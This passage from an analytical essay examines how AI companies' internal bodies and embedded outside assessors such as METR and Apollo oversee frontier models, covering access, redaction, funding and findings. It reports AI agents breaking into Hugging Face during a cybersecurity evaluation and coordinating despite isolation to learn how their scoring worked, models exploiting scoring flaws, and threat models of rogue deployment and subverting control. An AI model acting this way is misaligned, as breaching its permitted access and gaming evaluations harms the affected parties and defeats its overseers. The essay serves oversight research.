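Sam Altman's dismissal shows how hard such powers can be to use. OpenAI's directors removed him in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable equity. Anthropic's general counsel at the time told worried customers and investors that this couldn't happen at his company, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He presumably meant that nobody would suddenly remove the chief executive, which is less reassuring to someone who wants the trust to be able to do so in an emergency. Anthropic's employees now have far more money at stake than OpenAI's had, and they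 could put similar pressure on the directors.

### Closeness and power

The table compares the five bodies. The entry for internal audit describes what its advocates propose, because no frontier company is known to have built such a unit.

| Body | Who sets its questions? | Who pays it, and who can dismiss it? | What may it see? | Who can block publication? | Who must answer its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
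| Anthropic Institute | Its leaders, with advice from the trust and other staff | Anthropic | Internal data and models | Probably Anthropic's leaders, as there is no public rule | Nobody, though Anthropic promises to listen |
| Alignment Stress-Testing Team | Management sets the remit, and the team designs experiments | Anthropic | Models, and the evidence behind risk reports | Anthropic | The authors of a report, in practice |
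| Internal audit | The chief auditor, with the board's approval | The company pays, and the board can dismiss | Whatever the audit requires | The board, since reports are usually private | Management, which replies to the board |
| OpenAI's committee | Its members, largely from what executives bring them | OpenAI's foundation | Briefings and test results | OpenAI and its foundation | Management, if it wants to release the model |
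| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Founders and employees together can overrule it | Mostly what Anthropic gives it | No public rule | The directors it elects |

People who work for the company every day have the best access, and also influence that a formal power can't replace. A researcher who knows the engineers can suggest fixing a problem while a model is still in training, before anyone has announced a launch date, whereas an outsider who found the same problem a month after release could only ask for a correction. Anthropic says that the institute will shape the company's decisions, for example through analyses of cyber threats that affect how it releases technology.

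A company can cut an internal safety team's budget, change its members' jobs or give its computing power to someone else. The possibility alone can influence the team. If it wants to keep its place in meetings, it may learn to object only on issues where it expects to win. Each decision to stay quiet may be good tactics, but together they can leave many questions unasked.

The trust and OpenAI's committee are safer from this kind of pressure, but they depend on insiders for information. Anthropic expects the institute's work to become an important source for the trust. A founder runs the institute, so the trustees would still be learning about the company from one of the people they oversee.

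One critic of the trust has suggested that a member of Anthropic's alignment staff should report directly to the trust. Ideally, the trust would employ this researcher, who would own no shares and whom Anthropic couldn't dismiss. The researcher would be close enough to notice a problem, and the trustees could raise it with the directors. Anthropic would have to rely on another body's employee to keep its secrets, but it already has to do that with assessors from METR.

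### A reason to stop asking, or an ally

A separate institute also changes what people expect of the internal safety team. A manager who doesn't want a study of dependence can turn it down by saying that it belongs to the institute. The institute may reply that the safety team should do it, because the cause lies in how the company trains Claude. The study may then never be done, even if nobody openly opposes it.

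Whether this happens depends on how the company divides the work. In the earlier example, each person had a 40% chance of preferring not to know. If the same is true of the safety team and the institute, and each topic belongs to only one of them, the chance that someone studies it is 60%, the same as with a single team. If either may study any topic, the chance rises to 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The real figure would be lower, because both groups work for the same company and own its shares. Even so, some overlap between their remits would be worthwhile, even if they occasionally did the same work twice.

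An institute could also give safety team members someone to approach when their manager turns them down. Clark can take a concern to the other founders, which few safety researchers could do on their own. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, joined the institute to link economic research to the training and development of models.

Anthropic says its Societal Impacts team turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour and into new tests. The company could show that this includes unwelcome findings by publishing a few cases in which a result led it to change a feature that was making money. It could also let either group begin a study on any topic, and keep a record of proposals passed from one group to the other. An auditor or trustee could use that record to ask why a proposal had gone back and forth for six months without anyone starting the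 study.

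## The terms on which outside assessors work inside AI companies

Internal institutes, audit teams and board committees all belong to the company they examine. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to admit embedded assessors from other organisations. The detailed terms of their agreements largely determine whether these assessors can ask questions that insiders don't.

### From a pledge to agreements

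On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He also promised to let independent observers work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, as thezvi recounts. Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", meaning they could use nearly the same tools and documents, and talk to nearly the same colleagues, as a staff member doing similar work. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, his promise followed alarm over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

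Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how embedded evaluators, unlike outside testers, could observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff involved. They could also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, a topic missing from the Anthropic Institute's agenda.

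On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description includes the employee-like access Altman had promised, so a company could probably honour the Accord while giving assessors much less. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, it cited the Accord but, as thezvi points out, didn't mention Altman's pledge.

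In negotiations with outside assessors, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what the assessors could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

This bargaining is hardest when a trade secret is also evidence of a risk. The secret design of GPT-6 Astra, for example, raised doubts about whether people can still monitor its reasoning. An assessor who can't describe the design may struggle to explain the risk. Companies also have reason to fear leaks. In August METR disclosed two notable security incidents of its own from earlier in the year, including one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models.

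### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

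In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it works with outside assessors because it wants to account for its decisions in public but can't publish all the evidence behind them. Some of that evidence would help attackers, and some, such as details of training and computing power, would help competitors. An assessor can examine the evidence and give the public a reasoned conclusion without reproducing it.

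METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact material before publication, but only on narrow grounds, such as protecting customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). METR may tell readers what kind of material it redacted and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material itself.

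METR's staff don't have access to the same three kinds of information in the first place, and each restriction limits what they can study. Without customer data, METR can't study whether Claude makes its users dependent on it. Without access to the architecture, METR can test how well people can follow a model's reasoning but can't check whether a new design will make this harder.

The exclusion of privileged material is harder to judge. Any company needs to consult its lawyers in confidence, and letting an assessor read their advice might weaken the company's position in court. But a company could also involve lawyers in an awkward study, as the presentation at Meta advised, and so withhold it from an assessor. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has done this. METR could guard against it by asking Anthropic to list the subject and date of each study it withheld as privileged.

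Even narrow redactions can matter. In November METR published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was developing its models, and said the company's redactions had limited the detail it could give. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to develop AI faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't tell how much each influenced the redactions.

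METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic, which is developing three levels of access:

1. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the middle receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.
3. At the top, they get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the middle.

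METR is the only evaluator at the top level so far, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says its partnerships with organisations other than METR, including Accenture, are at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights. Anthropic is also in early talks with several other organisations, such as Hugging Face.

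Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He also rejects Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, because examiners at large banks work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

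Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or one METR assessor for about every 880, while the FAA had one engineer for every 60 of Boeing's representatives. The comparison is rough, since most of Anthropic's employees don't assess risks and METR can concentrate on those who do. But a small team has to skip some topics, and it will tend to skip those that nobody has pointed out to it.

### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

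OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, the day California sued the company. It had signed agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says these organisations will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control | Six people for four months |
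| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that staff can find and fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run, with a further assessment of monitoring not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside the company |

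In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. This can teach the model to cheat if cheating scores well, so METR and Apollo both want to examine the training.

Apollo will test four claims that OpenAI would like to make, all of which must be true for its models to be safe to train and use: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests don't provoke it, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. To test the first claim, Apollo can examine unreleased models, copies saved during training, training data, and records of what staff did when they saw a problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that the two organisations had worked together before. In one project, they tested OpenAI's attempts to train models not to scheme.

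Within its assigned run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

Transluce's task comes closest to the problem of unasked questions, because it covers both the quality of OpenAI's tests and what they leave out. OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence decisions to release a model. But Transluce will look for gaps only in tests of alignment, so a missing study of how ChatGPT affects its users would be outside its task.

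### Talking to staff

OpenAI's most disputed terms govern conversations with employees. Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to additional employees.

Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two days because it was slowing down a training run. Apollo can't publish this on her word. It must find independent proof, for example in the monitoring records, or get OpenAI to attest formally to what happened. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

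The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken and an assessor shouldn't publish gossip. A refusal also gives readers some information. Unlike the buyers in Dye's model, they know that OpenAI heard the question and declined to confirm the answer, though they may not know what the question was. OpenAI could decline because the claim was false, secret or embarrassing, and Apollo's report would look the same in each case. Several refusals on one subject would be more informative than a single one.

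Having to tell the company about a conversation may do more damage than attestation. Suppose ten employees know of a problem, and each has a 20% chance of raising it with an assessor in private. The chance that at least one raises it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If each employee's chance falls to 2% when the company will hear about the conversation, the chance that at least one raises it falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. These percentages are invented, but the October dismissals give OpenAI's staff a reason to be cautious.

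Assessors also have no access to the company's internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said employees help assessors see what they are missing. Talking to employees is probably the easiest way for an outsider to discover a question that nobody has officially asked.

### The two sets of terms compared

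METR works under both companies' terms, which makes it the clearest basis for comparison.

| Test | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets its questions? | METR, on risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI and the assessor agree a scope, and METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Who pays it, and who can dismiss it? | METR pays for itself, but Anthropic invited it and could presumably end the arrangement | METR takes no payment, but OpenAI chose all four and in many cases approves each team member |
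| What may it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Selected models, data, records and staff, without Slack |
| Who can block publication? | Nobody, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and decline to confirm what staff say, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
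| Who must answer its findings? | No outsider can make Anthropic act | No outsider can make OpenAI act |

OpenAI's publication terms are better than the table might suggest. Apollo says that OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. A reader who learns that Apollo couldn't examine a certain stage of training will at least not assume that it found no problems there. The table also shows Anthropic's best terms. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so its publication terms are worse than Apollo's with OpenAI.

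Anthropic's clearest advantage over OpenAI is the scope of what outside assessors can examine. METR can look at company practices at Anthropic, so it could examine whether launch schedules leave enough time for testing or whether the company has kept a promise. thezvi objects that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Even a well-run assessment of an agreed training run can't reveal a problem in how OpenAI decides which runs to assess.

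Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has let outside assessors study slow harm to users. Anthropic does not give METR access to customer data, and OpenAI's assessors all work on alignment, safeguards or monitoring. Anthropic's spring pilot came closer to the question of dependence than any of the autumn agreements.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics agree that the November terms fall short of employee-like access. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and aren't there just to do one specific job. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. His former colleague Mikita Balesni says that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors had to, given Altman's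 public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Both men are in a dispute with OpenAI, but their objection rests mainly on terms that OpenAI and Apollo have published.

Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each assessor. It also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The intellectual property exception is very broad, because OpenAI's main assets are its models and training methods. The magazine discloses a conflict of interest, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

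OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI is right about the standards, and Anthropic said the same in September. But even without an industry standard, it is clear that an employee can normally message any colleague, and Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier.

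The programme is still a large advance on what OpenAI had allowed before. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site over three visits, or 18 person-days. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend roughly 500 person-days. That is enough time to follow up a surprising result with a new experiment, which is hard to do on a short visit.

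thezvi's view is that OpenAI deserves credit for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it, and that the pledge remains unmet. Both seem right, although ITPro sees political pressure behind the programme. The next agreements will show whether this really was a first phase. If OpenAI gives Transluce its follow-on study, settles METR's second assessment and lets assessors speak to staff in private, the critics will have less to complain about. An offer of four more narrow projects would suggest that Korbak was right.

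### Who funds the assessors

Donations fund METR. It says that it accepts no payment for assessing risks, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens. Tokens are the units in which companies measure use of their models, so METR can use the models for free. It spends the tokens on its research and engineering as well as on evaluations, and would have to replace them if a company withdrew them. This gives the companies some leverage over METR, though much less than control over its salaries would.

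David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That addresses financial conflicts, but not friendships or shared beliefs. AI safety is a small field where many people know each other, and Murrie's experiment with forensic experts suggests that someone can favour one side without noticing. A shared belief that AI is dangerous could also make METR too ready to find fault. Assessors from different backgrounds would help with both problems.

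Accenture has a more obvious conflict. Anthropic is paying for its work directly, while saying in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Stanciuc (2026) points out this contradiction in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Having several clients should make Accenture less dependent on any one of them. But it also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it would lose business if they came to think the technology was unsafe.

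On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independent evaluation requires. They asked that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators. They also asked that evaluators have no other significant business with these companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

These conditions are minimal and allow payment. A fixed fee satisfies the last one even if the evaluator fears that a harsh report would end its chances of another contract next year. Accenture would fail the condition about other business if it earns much from helping clients use Claude. METR appears to meet all the conditions.

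Goodfire is harder to classify because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If so, Goodfire clearly values its independence, but its owners also know how much OpenAI might pay for the company and may not want to damage its relationship with OpenAI. Apollo advertises its own product, Watcher, on the page that announces its pilot with OpenAI. If it hopes to sell Watcher to AI companies, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

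OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which presumably restrict moves between an assessor and the company. A waiting period makes sense because AI companies pay far more than a nonprofit can, and an assessor who hopes to work for one may write less critical reports. Disclosure alone is a weaker safeguard, as the jar-of-coins experiment showed.

Even an assessor with no money at stake depends on the company for access. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. Anthropic may only want to see careful work and good security first, but SecureBio could reasonably worry that a damning review would make Anthropic less likely to agree.

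METR is in a stronger position than SecureBio. If Anthropic expelled METR's team after an embarrassing report, journalists would notice, and the company would appear to have broken Amodei's promise. A little-known assessor can't rely on this protection. A company can still punish a well-known assessor less visibly, by answering its requests slowly or declining to renew its agreement.

Anthropic favours pooled or government funding as a remedy, but that would change only part of this. Gujarat's reformed system also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own assessors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned that oversight shouldn't rest with a handful of entities, though few organisations are qualified to do it.

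### Proposed standards and coming laws

METR published its proposals the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. Another METR proposal from October describes how to judge the worst things a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. Ideally, METR would have the same access to code and infrastructure for experiments on unreleased models as an employee studying similar questions.

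OpenAI's terms compare well with these proposals on openness about limits but poorly on private interviews. Privacy for witnesses and disclosure of missing evidence would be as useful to a rival assessor as to METR, so METR's own interest in gaining more access is no reason to dismiss the proposals.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, instead proposes how to run and report a test. It recommends that evaluators state exactly what claim the test supports, describe the tools and budget the model had, and check for anything that could distort the score. In one of its examples, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the scoring, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

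The token budget can matter as much as the checks. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million in a simulated cyberattack, performance rose by up to 59% and was still climbing. A company could therefore get a reassuring result without falsifying anything by giving its assessor a small budget. Publishing the budget, as OpenAI recommends, would let readers see when this had happened.

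These rules would make an assessor's answers more reliable, but they don't cover who picks the questions, who pays or who may publish. A footnote also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, the subject of most of the work OpenAI commissioned in November.

As of December 2026, both companies' programmes depend on agreements they signed voluntarily. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators when they assessed catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty should make it harder for a company to respond to a bad report by ending outside assessments.

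Much will depend on the rules Illinois sets for choosing auditors. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, but they were unreliable while the plants picked and paid their auditors. A narrow definition of what auditors must check would also be a problem, because a company could pass every audit without anyone having looked for harms outside that definition.

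## What outside assessors have found, compared with the companies' own accounts

METR had judged AI companies on non-public evidence for a year before any of its staff had employee-like access to Anthropic. It reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, studied AI agents inside four companies in spring 2026, and investigated the attack on Hugging Face that summer. On 5 November 2026 it published an assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The companies have published their own accounts of most of these subjects.

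### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer starts from a document the company has written. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of that argument, so it knew what the public would not see. METR's staff acknowledged at the time that their methods would not work against a company trying to game the review.

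Anthropic wrote a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version, then a revised one it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. METR published both versions of its review and listed the differences between them, so readers can see how an outsider's opinion changed along with the company's argument, though this doesn't prove that METR's comments caused the revision.

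METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February risk report. It did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own earlier research, which had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially at an earlier stage than the report covered.

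These criticisms are of Anthropic's argument, and its conclusion could still have been right. Readers couldn't check the conclusion because it rested heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

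### Agents inside four companies

METR had more influence over the question in a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and in particular the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside their developer's control.

The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and study non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR's six main findings cover agents' means, possible motives and opportunities to cause harm deliberately. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise,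 the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Even a fully independent internal safety team could not have done this study, because Meta's staff, for example, can't inspect OpenAI's agents. Outsiders are better placed to ask some questions, such as how companies compare.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. By 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably responsible. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

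METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked and cared less about stealing the answers. A company can store the answers somewhere safer if agents only want those, but it may need to change the training if that has made them preoccupied with how they will be scored.

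The three outsiders spent six days on site, which gave them 144 working hours between them at eight hours a day. Even at ten seconds each, going through all 70,000 messages and files would take about 194 hours. Unless they did much of the reading elsewhere, they must have sampled the material or had AI models sort through it. They also depended on help from OpenAI's staff, especially Tomek Korbak, whom the company dismissed in October.

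METR seems to have brought its own questions, since in late July it had published a list of what an outside investigation of such an incident should find out, what access it might need, and how investigators should share the results. But Hugging Face itself discovered the attack, and OpenAI itself identified who was responsible. METR's main contribution was an independent explanation of why the agents had behaved as they did.

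METR may also have made OpenAI's own report more candid, though this can't be measured. The two reports came out together, and a company is unlikely to play down an attack when it knows that an outsider has seen the same records. Any such effect apparently didn't extend to OpenAI's other incidents, most of which the company hadn't disclosed, according to California's complaint.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

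If AI speeds up AI research, a company will have its next model sooner, and that model may speed up research further. Dangerous capabilities could then appear before anyone has prepared for them. The companies hold most of the evidence about whether this is happening.

At Anthropic's invitation, METR investigated whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow progress. The results are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company began the process earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

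The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 person-weeks, compared with fewer than four on site for the Hugging Face investigation. METR spent most of its free tokens from Anthropic on data analysis, so it presumably used Anthropic's models to analyse Anthropic's data. This poses little risk for a calculation that somebody else could repeat, but more if a model has to judge what the data mean.

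METR's access was very broad. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its description of the material, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also held about 15 interviews. It had agreed their scope with Anthropic in advance, and they excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

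METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. They collected and analyzed data and commented on METR's work. METR may have picked up some of their assumptions, and if neither of them thought to mention a useful set of figures, METR might not have known to ask for it.

#### The estimate

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were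 closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends on models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. thezvi points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace, an argument that no longer works once the internal models are included.

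METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the scores in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The ratio depends heavily on the starting rate, since 19 points a year is 1.9 times 10 but only 1.4 times 13.5. Bot Mutiny describes two possible reasons METR gives for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

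METR also warns that AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to check, such as fixing a bug until the software passes its tests, over tasks such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Anthropic might be improving its models quickly at the first kind of task and much more slowly at the second. But METR's estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated how much models improved in practical use. These caveats appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text.

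#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little of the work fully on its own, though there are signs this will change soon.

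Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, those using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. These figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls, so they are open to some of the objections that METR made to Anthropic's survey in May. METR calls the new figures hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the company's earlier claim of a fourfold gain and calls for a third party to survey Anthropic's staff.

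AI can speed up some tasks a lot while speeding up the whole project much less. If AI makes half of a ten-week project 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, the project will still take 5.4 weeks, so the researcher is working less than twice as fast. Experiments may also have to wait for computing power, however quickly somebody writes the code.

METR's conclusion surprised many people, including its own staff, who had expected diminishing returns to make a marked acceleration unlikely. They still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence, but most of those on the project came to believe that the pace had about doubled.

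One of their colleagues had already reached a partial answer without any special access. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that AI coding tools must have more than doubled its researchers' output, assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. Others at METR disagreed, and only Claude had checked his mathematics. Kwa was also estimating researchers' output, which doesn't translate directly into better models. Still, his estimate shows that an outsider could ask this question using only public figures, although access allowed METR to give an answer that most of its team accepted.

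### What Anthropic had already told the public

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 covering February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low", but with less confidence, because its models now scored too well on its best tests for the results to be informative. It also disclosed that a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological content had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

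Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report that it gave to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the company's central estimate there as just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

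METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

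This is close to the softened answer in the hypothetical study of dependence, which was true but misleading. A factor of 1.97 is below two, and Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which is a reason to think Anthropic was sincere. But a reader of the public report would have imagined a lower number, and would not have known that Anthropic thought the factor might already have passed two. It's also hard to see how saying "roughly two" could have helped a competitor.

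METR published a review of the August report's misalignment section on 20 October and a review of its automated R&D section on 5 November. In the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. She thinks Anthropic has now passed the point its own policy describes as dramatic acceleration.

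Anthropic and METR could agree that the risk was low in July and still disagree about what the company should have done. An early warning is meant to start preparations while the risk is low, so a company that recognises the warning three months late has three fewer months to prepare.

#### Two figures that measure different things

According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, short of a doubling, in the system card it released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Six weeks later METR published its figure of about two, which seems to contradict Anthropic's estimate.

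Anthropic was estimating how much faster its work goes with AI than without it. METR's headline figure compares the present rate of improvement with the past rate, whatever the cause. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 20. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 10 points, scores would be rising by 12 points a year without it, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (20 ÷ 12). Scores would have to be rising by 24 points a year for AI alone to have doubled the rate.

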